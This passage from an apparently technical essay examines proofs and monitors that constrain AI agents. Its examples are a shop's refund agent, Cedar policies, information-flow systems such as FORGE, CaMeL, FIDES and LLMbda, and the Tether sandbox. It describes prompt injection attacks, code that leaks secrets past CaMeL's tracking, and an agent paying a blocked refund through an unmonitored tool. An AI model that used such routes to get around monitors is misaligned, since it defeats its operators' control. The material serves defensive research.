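- The order of the policies, and any duplicates among them, make no difference.
- Evaluating only the policies that Cedar selects as relevant gives the same decision as evaluating all of them.
- A policy that passes Cedar's validator, which checks it against a declared list of data types, never causes a type error.
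- Every function terminates.

The model has 1,673 lines and the proofs have 5,714. Most of the proof effort went into the validator. These properties hold for every Cedar policy, so none of them is specific to refunds or to £200.

If a policy causes an error during evaluation, the authorizer ignores that policy. This is harmless for a permit, because the request then fails unless another policy permits it, but ignoring a forbid may let a request through. Validation prevents type errors if requests have the declared form, but *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) lists arithmetic overflow as another source of errors. It is therefore safer to write a limit as a condition on a permit, as in the example above, than as a forbid that makes exceptions to a broad permit.

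### Testing the production code against the model

AWS's services run a separate program, not the Lean model. This production version is 15,693 lines of Rust, a mainstream language. Disselkoen and colleagues considered running compiled Lean code instead, but few programmers know Lean, it lacks many libraries, and faults would have been hard to trace. They judged that tools for proving Rust code correct were not ready for a program like theirs.

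Instead, they connected the two versions through differential random testing. A generator produces millions of random policies, data sets and requests, and both versions process each of them. Any disagreement means that at least one version is wrong. For parts that have no Lean model, such as the parser that reads policy text, they used property-based testing, which checks a general rule on random inputs. One such rule is that printing a policy and reading it back must give the same policy. By early 2024, the methods had found the following bugs:

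| Method | Part of Cedar | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Validator | 4 |
| Differential testing | Authorizer and evaluator | 6 |
| Differential testing | Validator | 4 |
| Property-based testing | Parser and formatter | 8 |
| Property-based testing | Validator | 3 |

Testing found 21 bugs and proof found four, but the two methods examined different things, so the counts don't show that testing is better. Proof revealed that a validator function never finished on certain rare inputs, which the tests had missed. The tests found an error in the Lean model, which wrongly rejected a valid way of writing an internet address. A proof can be sound even when the model it is about is faulty, so it helps to have a second version to compare the model with.

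Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed, including the function that never finished. The most worrying was in the Rust version of the `in` operator, which is central to access decisions because it checks, for example, whether a user belongs to a group. The generator never produced an input that exposed the bug, but the team fixed it before releasing Cedar as open source. They also found that 35.5% of the conditions from one generator were just "true" or "false", which tests very little. A new generator reduced that share to 9.7%.

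So Cedar is "formally verified" only in a limited sense. Lean has checked proofs about its model, but the evidence that the program making the decisions matches that model, though strong, is incomplete. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) instead generates the enforcement code from the specification, so that a proof also covers the link between them. Its rule language is narrower than Cedar's, and the paper acknowledges that both approaches change what must be trusted without removing the need for trust.

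### Checking a policy with a solver

Whether the shop's own policy is right is a separate question. Unlike ordinary program code, Cedar policies can be checked against all possible requests at once. A compiler turns them into logical formulas for an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. To compare two policies, the solver looks for a request that one allows and the other denies. It returns any such request as a counterexample, and if none exists, the policies are equivalent.

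*AutoCedar* (2026) points out that many requirements can be written as Cedar policies. That would help with the mistake in AWS's documentation, where the requirement is a refund of "$500 or less" but the policy permits only amounts below $500. Suppose someone writes the requirement as a second policy with the condition `amount <= 500`. Checking only whether the original policy ever permits more than the requirement does will miss the mistake, because the solver correctly finds that it never does. Checking whether the two policies are equivalent will reveal it, because the solver returns a refund of exactly $500 as a case where they differ. An auditor therefore needs to know which check the vendor ran. Neither check will find the mistake if the person who writes the second policy repeats it.

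The method is particularly useful for checking changes to a policy. AWS gives the example of a shop whose agent may grant bulk discounts on orders of 50 items or more, except on limited editions. An editor adds a condition so that the exception applies only above 200 items. This narrows the exception, so the agent may now discount an order of 73 limited-edition items, even though an extra condition looks like a tightening. The solver reports the new policy as more permissive.

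Torlak built Lean versions of five such analyses and proved them sound (if an analysis reports no violation, none exists) and complete (every violation it reports is real). The proofs assume that the solver itself is correct. Most of the work went into the components that the analyses share, which took 158 hours to code and 505 hours to prove. The five analyses then took less than an hour to write and seven hours to prove. Work on the proofs also exposed subtle bugs during development. The analyses found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications, such as a policy that had no effect because another already covered it.

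The proofs cover only the Lean model of Cedar. The production service again runs a Rust version, which AWS tests daily against the Lean one. The proofs therefore don't establish the claim in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* that analysis results exactly match how policies behave in production.

### Cedar as a monitor for agents

AWS now uses Cedar to control agents through a gateway between an agent and its tools. The gateway denies every tool call that no policy permits. It also omits tools that the policies would always deny from the list it gives the agent. When a customer installs a set of policies, the service first analyses it for policies that allow everything, deny everything or have no effect (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026, *Prove It, Part 2*). These checks are useful, but the $500 mistake would pass all of them.

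Buliani and colleagues also write that limits such as a refund cap hold however anyone prompts the agent and whatever bugs the customer's code contains. This claim is too strong, because a policy can depend on information that the model supplies. One of AWS's own example policies forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order, but it takes the order date from the arguments of the tool call, which the model writes. If a manipulated model supplied a more recent date and the refund tool didn't check it, a late refund could go through even though Cedar applied the rule correctly.

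AWS went further in December 2026 with a preview of Greenlight, a service that, according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026), turns plain-language instructions into rules that can be checked separately from the model. inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* adds that Greenlight is also meant to derive rules from existing business processes and agents' past behaviour.

Cedar's main limitation for agents is that it decides each request in isolation. It uses the request, the policies and the data the application supplies, and stores nothing afterwards. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, call it "stateless by design" and note that this limits workflows that depend on the order of actions. In terms of the theorem, Cedar supplies the decision D but not the transition T. The refund policy above requires an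 open approval but cannot close one. If the shop's payment program does not close it, the agent can collect £240 twice. All seven of Cedar's proven properties would still hold, and the solver would still report, correctly, that the policy permits no large refund without an open approval. To prove the shop's actual rule, somebody has to model the payment program as well and carry out the induction.

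Cedar has no memory of earlier steps, so the surrounding program usually keeps the history and passes it to Cedar as data. That program then becomes part of the trusted computing base. Mondl and colleagues tested Cedar rules on recorded runs of an agent that works with simulated medical records. A language model had written most of the rules from a policy document. One rule stops the agent from repeating a write, and another requires it to have retrieved the patient's record first.

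On ordinary tasks with no attack, the rules blocked all 89 runs in which an agent with unrestricted tools tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues count this as a strong result, and the agents may well have broken the written policy, since the two rules that fired most often required them to restate the patient's details and obtain confirmation before writing. But the experiment measured how much of the policy the rules enforced, not whether an agent could still do its work under them, so a one-line policy that denied every write would have scored just as well.

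## Proofs about where information can flow

The shop's other rule, that no email may carry customer data outside the company, is harder to enforce than the refund rule because the model can reword the data. If a customer's record gives an address in Leeds and an unpaid bill of £60, the email might say "your old neighbour up north is behind on her payments". A filter that searches outgoing emails for names, addresses and card numbers would let this through. The systems below therefore track where a message's content came from, whatever its wording.

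The shop also has to decide what counts as outside. If another company hosts the model, customer data leaves the shop as soon as the agent puts the record into a prompt. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) assume that outsiders cannot see what goes to and from the model. A shop that relies on their proof has to cover that gap another way, such as through a contract with its model provider.

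### Noninterference compares two runs

A label is a mark on a piece of data that records who may learn it (confidentiality) or who may have influenced it (integrity). Taint is a label that spreads, so anything the agent derives from the data carries it too. When two pieces of data are combined, the result carries the restrictions of both. If Ann, Ben and Cem may read one document and Ben, Cem and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cem may read a summary of both.

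Labels are a means to an end. The property that they are supposed to secure is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982: changing the secret must not change what an outsider sees. Write p for the public inputs, s₁ and s₂ for two possible versions of the secret data, and outside(...) for everything an outsider can observe in a run:

```
for all p, s₁, s₂:
    outside(run(p, s₁)) = outside(run(p, s₂))
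```

For a model that chooses at random, the two sides are the probabilities of what the outsider sees.

A single trace cannot show whether this holds. Suppose agent A emails "Your case is closed" to every customer, while agent B sends that message only to customers who owe money and tells the others "Your case is open". For a customer who owes money, both agents produce the same trace, but only B reveals the debt. To tell them apart, an investigator has to know what the agent would have sent in a different run, in which the customer owed nothing.

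Schneider's result implies that a monitor that only watches and blocks cannot enforce noninterference exactly. It can enforce a stricter rule that can be checked on a single run, such as blocking every external message that depends on secret data. This rule stops agent B, but it makes agents less useful because it also blocks harmless messages, such as those from an agent that reads the record and then sends everyone the same text. A proof then has to show that the labels never miss a dependency.

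### Blocking emails that depend on the record

Palumbo and colleagues built their Datalog monitor, FORGE, around a graph of events. For the shop's complaint, a simplified graph might contain these:

| Event | What happens | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | The customer's complaint arrives | |
| e2 | The agent asks for her record | e1 |
| e3 | The record arrives | e2 |
| e4 | The agent proposes an email to her | e1, e2, e3 |

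The email rule needs two further rules that say when an event carries a secret:

```
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The record is a sensitive input, so the engine derives HasSecret(e3). The email depends on e3, so the engine derives HasSecret(e4), and then Deny(e4). Rewording the data doesn't change the result, because the rules don't use the text.

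The same feature makes the rule block too much. FORGE cannot detect which parts of its context the model used, so it treats each model output as depending on every message the model received. Once the agent has read the record, it can no longer send the customer even the words "Your refund has been paid". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the general problem label explosion, in which all data eventually carries all labels and the labels no longer distinguish anything. The laxer example rule from Palumbo and colleagues would not help here, because the untrusted text it checks for is already in the complaint.

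FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy derives a denial for it, provided that complete mediation and faithful observation hold. The guarantee covers each run separately, and Palumbo and colleagues do not prove noninterference. The graph contains only events that happened, so it can miss what an agent learns from not receiving a message. Suppose one agent reads customer records and warns a second agent about customers who owe money, and the second emails a discount offer to every customer it was not warned about. An offer then reveals that the customer has no debt, but the graph might not connect the offer to any record.

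In a small first test, a GPT-4.1-mini agent had to summarise a document that contained instructions to send top-secret files to an outside address. The agent sent the files in all five trials when its only safeguard was a prompt against leaks, and in none with FORGE. With FORGE, it still completed a harmless task in every trial, but that task was to email an internal report to a colleague, so the test could not measure how many legitimate external emails the rules would block.

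The larger test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks in which some tool results contain hidden instructions. Palumbo and colleagues ran 97 benign tasks and 949 attacked ones, five times each, with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. In the results below, the agent received the user's request again after every batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

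| Added defence | Benign tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the permitted tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, stricter information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

Without the repeated prompts, the provenance policy cut successful attacks from 25.2% to 1.7%, while benign completion fell from 79.0% to 57.3%.

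The provenance policy differs from the email rule above. It checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its target comes from an acceptable source, so it can allow a payment even after the agent has read untrusted text. The stricter policy, which Palumbo and colleagues took from Costa and colleagues, forbids consequential actions in that situation and also forbids disclosure to unauthorised recipients. It is closer to what the shop wants, but under it the agent could complete only a third of its benign tasks.

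AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocked the harmful call. Without those cases, the attack success rates are 0.2% for the provenance policy and 0.3% for the stricter one. The remaining successes involve the agent's final text reply, which FORGE did not check in this experiment. In the shop, that reply may go straight to the customer, so the monitor would have to check it like any other external message. The experiment used one fixed attack method, so the rates do not show how often an attacker who adapts to the policy would succeed.

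### Separating the plan from the data

The email rule blocks so much because one model both reads the record and writes the email. Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed splitting the work between two models, a design known as the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools and can only return values.

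CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, refines this design by having the privileged model write its plan as a program. For the shop, the program might be:

```
complaint = read_complaint(4711)
order     = ask_quarantined("Which order is this about?", complaint)
record    = read_record(order)
refund(order, record.price)
send_email(record.email, "Your refund has been paid.")
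```

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes how an interpreter then tracks dependencies between values and checks the policy at each tool call. The text of this email is a constant, so it does not depend on the record, and the email can be sent if the policy accepts the customer's own address as a recipient. If the quarantined model had written the text from the record, the text would carry the record's label however it was worded. A hidden instruction in the complaint might make the quarantined model return the wrong order number, but it cannot add a step to the program.

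CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is complete, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe two leaks. One is a trick from the 1970s. Applied to the shop, where `overdue` is a secret that is true if the customer owes money, it looks like this:

```
leak = True
tmp  = True
if overdue: tmp  = False
if tmp:     leak = False
if leak:    send_email("outsider@example.com", "She owes money")
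```

If the customer owes money, the interpreter sets `tmp` to false and labels it secret. It then skips the assignment to `leak`, so `leak` is never labelled secret and the email goes out. If she owes nothing, `tmp` stays true and public, `leak` becomes false, and no email goes out. An outsider can tell whether she owes money by whether the email arrives, even though no value labelled secret reaches the email.

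The other leak is outside the interpreter. When a plan fails, an ordinary Python loop that does not track labels tries again. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. A ten-digit account number has about 33 bits, so 34 attempts would be enough to reveal it.

CaMeL completes far fewer tasks with its policy checks on. When Garby and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, it completed 32 of 48 runs with the checks off and 18 with them on. No attack succeeded in the runs that finished with the checks on, but only one succeeded with them off, so the separation of plan and data had already stopped nearly all the attacks.

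### Labelling the planner's context

In FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, one model chooses each tool call after seeing the last result, as in an ordinary agent loop. FIDES gives the model's whole context a label. When a tool returns something with a stricter label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, so the label of its context doesn't change. If the model needs information from the hidden data, it can query a quarantined model, which answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no. Before a consequential call, FIDES checks that the call came from a trusted context, and before a message goes out, it checks that every recipient is allowed to read the contents.

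Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy requires that, for any fixed sequence of actions, changing the secret doesn't change what those actions write to public places. But the secret may influence which sequence the agent chooses, so Agent B, with its "closed" and "open" emails, can satisfy explicit secrecy and still reveal who owes money. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because noninterference would forbid almost any publicly visible call after the agent had read a secret. Their proof also treats the model as a deterministic function, which a model on a shared server usually isn't.

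On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. With the policy checks on, none did, after Costa and colleagues manually excluded a few cases they considered harmless or wrongly scored. However, they labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The result therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not that a company would label its own data correctly.

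The completion rates without an attack show how much hiding data in variables helps:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where the policy already permitted many tools in untrusted contexts and the model often mishandled the variables. A stronger model, o1, raised the travel figure to 68%. FIDES hid untrusted data but not confidential data in these tests, so the tests do not show how well an agent would work if it could not see customer records.

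### A language with a noninterference theorem

Garby and colleagues instead designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which noninterference holds for every program. A program can send text to a model, receive a reply, make a temporary copy of the conversation and clear it. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. The interpreter also labels the current point in the program with any secrets that determined whether execution reached it.

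That last label closes the gap in CaMeL. Suppose a program tells the model to remember "no", then tells it to remember "yes" instead only if the customer owes money. The interpreter stops at the second instruction because a secret determines whether that instruction is added to a public conversation.

The theorem has to allow for such stops as well as for chance. Take two runs whose inputs differ only in their secrets, and let μ₀(q) and μ₁(q) be their probabilities of producing a visible result q. These can add up to less than 1, because a run may never finish. The theorem states that some single list of probabilities ω covers both:

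```
μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q)  and  μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q)  for every q,
and the sum of all ω(q) is at most 1
```

Agent B always sends "closed" if the customer owes money and always sends "open" if she doesn't. ω would have to give both messages probability 1, but probabilities can't total more than 1, so no LLMbda program can behave like this. Suppose instead that, for a customer without debts, the agent sends "closed" 60% of the time and otherwise stops without a result. Then ω can give "closed" probability 1, and the theorem permits the difference. A secret may therefore affect whether a program finishes, but nothing else that an outsider sees. If both runs always finish, they must send each message with the same probability.

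The proof constructs ω from a second version of the interpreter, which skips any computation as soon as it depends on a secret and inserts an empty value instead. This version never uses the secrets, so it gives the same probabilities for both runs. It also reaches each visible result at least as often as the real interpreter does.

The proof, which Lean has checked, covers all programs in the language, including code that the model writes during a run. The theorem applies to the interpreter that actually calls the model, so it avoids the gap between Cedar's Lean model and its Rust version, although the compiler and the network code must still be trusted. A bigger limitation is the theory's assumption that all data sources are inside the program. Garby and colleagues wrote their simulated bank in LLMbda itself, but a real mail server would need a separate argument.

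They also built an agent, Randori, that tests its plan on artificial data until the plan works and only then runs it on the real data. This avoids a retry loop that could leak a secret bit by bit. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, about as many as CaMeL without checks and twice as many as CaMeL with them. With only 16 different tasks, though, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more. Across three models, Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Two thirds of the combinations of task and attack were easy to resist, because the attack needed a tool that the plan would never call.

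Part of this usefulness came from endorsement, an instruction that relabels untrusted data as trusted. When Garby and colleagues removed it, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. Endorsement also explains both successful attacks. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request.

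### Releasing data on purpose

Under strict noninterference, the shop could not tell the customer that it has refunded £240 for her coffee machine, because the amount and the product come from her record. Declassification is the deliberate release of protected data. The shop might decide that the product and the refund amount may go to the address on the order. If release(s) stands for the facts that the shop allows out, the theorem becomes:

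```
for all p, s₁, s₂ with release(s₁) = release(s₂):
    outside(run(p, s₁)) = outside(run(p, s₂))
```

The theorem now compares only records that agree on the released facts. Each further release point can remove more pairs from the comparison. If the shop released the whole record, no two different records would be left to compare, and the theorem would hold even for an agent that emails records to strangers. The formula also doesn't restrict who receives the facts or how often.

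A proof can't establish whether a release is acceptable, because that is a business decision. Even a very short answer can be sensitive. FIDES can let a policy accept yes-or-no answers because they carry only one bit, but if the question is whether a customer owes money, that bit is the whole secret. Answers that are harmless individually may also be harmful in bulk. For example, if a service confirms whether an email address belongs to a customer, an attacker can assemble the customer list by checking many addresses. Each release point therefore needs its own justification, covering what goes out, to whom, how often and who can trigger it.

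LLMbda at least makes such exceptions visible, since each one is an explicit instruction in the program. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data cannot leak secrets. The same construction shows that declassifying data preserves the integrity guarantee, but the theorem then no longer covers secrecy. In Randori, the model writes the plan and therefore chooses where to endorse data. It does so before it receives any untrusted data, but an auditor cannot review those choices in advance unless the surrounding program restricts them.

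*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a criterion that doesn't require a list of permitted releases. It compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if outsiders can learn no more about secrets through it than through the reference agent. An assistant whose job includes sending its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting can pass, but it fails if an injected instruction makes it send a password reset code as well.

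Dongol proved or refuted this property for 25 small example agents in Isabelle/HOL, another proof checker. One general theorem covers attacks that each inject a single call. It establishes that a monitor can secure every plan against them by withdrawing, before the agent first reads untrusted text, all the tools an attack could use. The shop's agent could then not answer a complaint after reading it.

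The criterion can also accept attacks that leak more than the planned task does. Suppose the task lets an outsider guess a customer's account number and replies "right" or "wrong". The outsider can distinguish any two account numbers with a suitable guess, so the criterion accepts an attack that makes the agent send the full number. The criterion applies only to agents with a fixed plan, whereas the shop's agent chooses each call as it goes.

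Dongol's examples also show how precisely a person must specify what they approve for release. If the manager approves "one email", an injected instruction can use up that approval to send private data before the planned reply goes out. Approving the exact text prevents this, because only that text can leave. Even then, an outsider who can time the reply may learn whether a secret matches the approved text. An injected attempt to send the secret succeeds only if the two match, and the reply then arrives one step early.

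## What the proof assumes about the running system

The refund theorem is about the monitored system M, a mathematical object made up of states, transitions and decisions. The shop runs a hosted model, a monitor written in ordinary code, a database, an operating system and a connection to a payment provider. Lean checks the proof without examining any of these components, so the theorem applies to the shop's money only to the extent that the running system behaves like M.

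Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to analyse. For an agent with a compliance proof, this becomes four obligations:

| Obligation | Anderson's requirement | What it means for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | Always invoked | No refund reaches the payment provider except through the monitor |
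| Faithful observation | None of the three | The monitor reads the true amount, order and approval |
| Correct trusted computing base | Tamper-proof | The agent cannot change the policy, the approvals or the monitor, and the software beneath them works |
| Agreement between model and code | Small enough to analyse | The deployed programs decide as D does and change the records as T does |

### A payment that bypasses the monitor

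Suppose the monitor checks every call to the refund tool. The agent also has a reporting tool, which downloads monthly statements from the payment provider without going through the monitor. The developer who set up the reporting tool gave it a key to the provider's web interface that also allows refunds. The monitor blocks a £240 refund because no approval is on file. The agent then sends the same request through the reporting tool, and the provider issues the refund.

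Let L be the list of large refunds in the shop's payment log, as before, and let P be the list of large refunds that the provider has really paid:

```
Proved:   every refund in L has its own approval
Wanted:   every refund in P has its own approval
Missing:  every refund in P is also in L
```

The theorem is still true. The monitor made no wrong decision, and an investigator who replayed its log would find nothing wrong. But the shop has broken its own rule, and it will find out only if somebody compares the log with the provider's statement. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) makes the same point about its own theorem, which covers agents that test websites for security holes. An action that bypasses the monitor makes the theorem inapplicable rather than false, because the real run is no longer one of the runs that the theorem describes.

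Testing cannot easily establish that every refund goes through the monitored payment service, because nobody can list every route a program might take to the payment provider. It is easier to control who holds the keys. If only the monitored service has a key that can pay refunds, the agent may find other routes to the provider but cannot use them to pay refunds. The shop then has to check a short list of keys and their permissions. Comparing the log with the statement each day is a useful backup, but it only detects a payment after it has gone out.

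Mediation can also lapse after someone has checked it, for example if an agent installs a tool that opens a route around the monitor. David and colleagues therefore require newly installed tools to run in a sandbox, a closed environment whose only exits lead through the monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows the monitor to consist of several checkpoints, such as a tool gateway and a network traffic filter, provided that together they cover every relevant action.

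The same paper classifies eleven real attacks on agents by the principles they violated. It finds a failure of complete mediation in three of them, tampering with the trusted computing base in two, and an insecure flow of information in all eleven. The attacks are hand-picked examples, so these counts do not measure how common each failure is. They do suggest that an organization can route every agent action through its controls and still be vulnerable to many attacks.

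### What the monitor can see

A monitor can receive every call and still misinterpret some of them. Suppose the refund tool expects amounts in pounds, but the engineer who wrote the monitor believed they were in pence. The agent proposes a refund of 240. The monitor reads this as £2.40, which is well below the limit, and allows it. The provider then pays £240. Every step of the proof is still correct for £2.40, the amount the monitor read.

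David and colleagues split this problem into obligations that somebody has to meet for each installation. Every real effect must appear to the monitor as a correctly described event. Every such event must reach the monitor before it takes effect, and must not take effect if the monitor denies it. If the rules restrict disclosure, the event must also list all the disclosed data that the rules are meant to cover. They call the basic condition the Effect Observability Assumption and state that they have not proved it in Lean.

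Their running example shows how much work this can be. A security firm's agent may test all subdomains of example.com, may use only GET and HEAD requests, which read web pages without changing them, may send at most 10,000 requests, and may report only to the firm's dashboard. A monitor in the operating system can observe every network connection, but web traffic is usually encrypted by the time it gets there, so the monitor can detect the destination but not the kind of request. To enforce the limit to GET and HEAD, the monitor has to sit higher up, for example in the tool that builds the request. Even "subdomains of example.com" needs interpretation, because a name can point to a machine that belongs to another company, and the name's owner can change where it points during the test. David and colleagues translate the names into a fixed list of addresses for a set period, and treat any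 change as a new question to settle.

### Tether: watching what a command does

Actions are hardest to observe when an agent can run arbitrary commands. A call to the refund tool includes the amount, but a call that runs a script reveals little about which files the script will read or where it will send them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind and others, therefore lets the command run first and then determines whether to keep its effects.

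The command runs in a disposable layer over the file system, so its changes go into a scratch area instead of onto the real disk. A local proxy holds back every network request. A tracing program records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. A component called Isolate translates this record into a sequence of abstract actions of eleven kinds, including read, write, copy and upload. A policy written in Lean then allows or denies each action. Tether makes the file changes permanent if the policy allows every action, and discards them otherwise. A held network request goes out only if the policy allows every action up to that point.

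The policy uses labels like those in the information-flow systems, one for each file and one for the agent's context. When a command copies a confidential customer list into a report, the report takes on the list's label. The same command to upload the report is therefore allowed before the copy and denied after it. The label follows the data through every later copy, so one rule covers chains of any length.

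System calls show which files a program read and wrote, but not which bytes went where. So if a script reads one file and then writes another, Isolate treats the second as containing data from the first. This can block harmless work, but it is meant to avoid missing a real data flow.

The policy that Sistla and colleagues used in their experiments has 24 rules. They proved in Lean that it guarantees seven invariants, for any starting state and for traces of any length:

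- Secret data never enters the agent's context, provided that the run starts without any there.
- Once the agent has read sensitive, secret or untrusted data, it cannot gain administrator rights.
- The agent cannot change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
- Once it has read such data, it cannot change the excepted files either, apart from caches.
- Secret data stays on the local network, and sensitive data goes no further than the application's own services.
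- No data reaches a host on the blocklist.
- If a task has a list of permitted hosts, the agent contacts no others outside the local network and the application's own services.

A language model helped write the proofs, which does no harm because Lean's checker rejects any invalid proof, whoever wrote it. The invariants would be hard to confirm by reading the rules, which have long lists of paths and exceptions.

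All seven are statements about abstract actions, so they hold for the real machine only if Isolate's translation is correct, which nobody has proved. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation instead. They generated random file workflows whose correct translation they knew, carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, and compared the policy's decision and the final labels with the expected ones. AWS tests Cedar's production code against its Lean model in a similar way.

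They also had a model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, try to break through the whole system in a small artificial environment. Over three versions of Tether, the attack success rate fell from 40% to 0% as they fixed the gaps that testing had exposed. The proofs did not protect against those gaps because all the gaps were in the translation. The 0% result is reassuring but limited, because it comes from one attacking model and ten tasks of up to 15 rounds each, and a second model discarded any attempt outside what Tether is designed to cover.

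### Which attacks Tether was tested on

In the main test, Tether blocked all 344 attacks. Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding and system-administration agents, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. They left out runs that needed outside services they could not imitate or that they could not replay from start to finish. Of the rest, they kept only runs in which each action ran in the foreground, Isolate could capture the action, and Tether had a model of what the action meant. This left 344 runs with an attack and 1,590 without.

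The selection removes most of the cases in which faithful observation would fail. The result is therefore good evidence that the policy blocks these attacks when Tether can observe them, but it doesn't estimate the share of all attacks that Tether would stop. Among the other replayable runs, Sistla and colleagues judge that 28.2% in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require someone to judge content, such as whether a permitted code change is malicious. They could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5% by forbidding background processes and database connections altogether, but the shop couldn't do this because its refund agent needs a database.

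Tether also blocked something in 74 of the 1,590 harmless runs, a false-positive rate of 4.7%. In 50 runs the agent had edited a protected file that the task didn't mention, and in seven it had contacted an undeclared host. Sistla and colleagues reasonably consider these denials correct. The other 17 resulted from the worst-case assumption about data. A command that searches a whole disk for a word opens every file, including secret ones, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them.

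A rate of 4.7% could still be a nuisance. If one run in a thousand contained an attack and Tether caught every attack, it would interrupt about 47 harmless runs for each real attack. The rate on new tasks may also be higher, because the team refined the policy on traces from the same benchmarks until the policy stopped blocking too much.

On the same runs, Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, caught 91.6% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 9.7%. Given Tether's policy in writing, it caught 89.2% with a false-positive rate of 3.5%, lower than Tether's. But the comparison favours Tether because it was restricted to runs that Tether can model. A language model that reads content might do better on some of the excluded runs.

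### The software underneath

Tether's trusted computing base contains the operating system's kernel, the tracing program, the disposable file layer, the network proxy, Isolate, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime. A fault in any of them can break the guarantee. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines, most of them in device drivers, so it is far too large for people to analyse completely. Sistla and colleagues exclude attacks on the kernel from their claims, as most work on sandboxes does.

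Size matters because the agent may be an attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares it to a hostile program on a computer, which can send the kernel any request. The shop's monitor must likewise handle malformed amounts, absurdly long order numbers and anything else a manipulated model might produce. The agent must also be unable to edit the policy file or add approvals to the database. This is easy to overlook with a coding agent, which may have permission to change the repository that contains its policy.

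Tether narrows the gap between model and code in one place, the policy engine, because the engine's Lean definition is also the program that makes the decisions. Cedar's production engine, by contrast, is a separate program in Rust. Tether's design is slower, and Sistla and colleagues suggest that a faster version could use a second program and random tests, as Cedar does.

The most thorough way to close the gap is to prove the production code correct. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues describe a proof in Isabelle/HOL that everything the kernel's C code can do is permitted by its formal specification. The proof rules out crashes and many common security holes in that code. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took roughly eleven person-years, not counting the work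 on tools and methods. Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein (2013) extended the result to the compiled machine code on one type of processor, so users of that version no longer have to trust the compiler.

Even so, the seL4 proof assumes several things:

- The processor and memory behave as their documentation describes.
- About 600 lines of hand-written assembly code are correct.
- The start-up code puts the kernel into a valid initial state.
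- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- Other devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory behind its back.

The seL4 proof also doesn't cover how long operations take, so a program might still learn a secret from timing. It covers only the kernel. If the shop ran its refund monitor on seL4, it could rely on the kernel to keep the agent out of the monitor's memory, provided somebody had configured the system that way. The shop would still need a proof of the monitor, and the agent could still pay refunds through the reporting tool. For most shops, spending eleven years on a kernel proof would make little sense, since a misplaced key is far more likely than a kernel bug. The effort makes more sense for a component that thousands of installations share.

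### Bugs found in verified systems

The remaining assumptions matter in practice. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three distributed research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers that have to stay consistent with one another, which is easy to get wrong. By reading and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers and some that gave clients wrong results.

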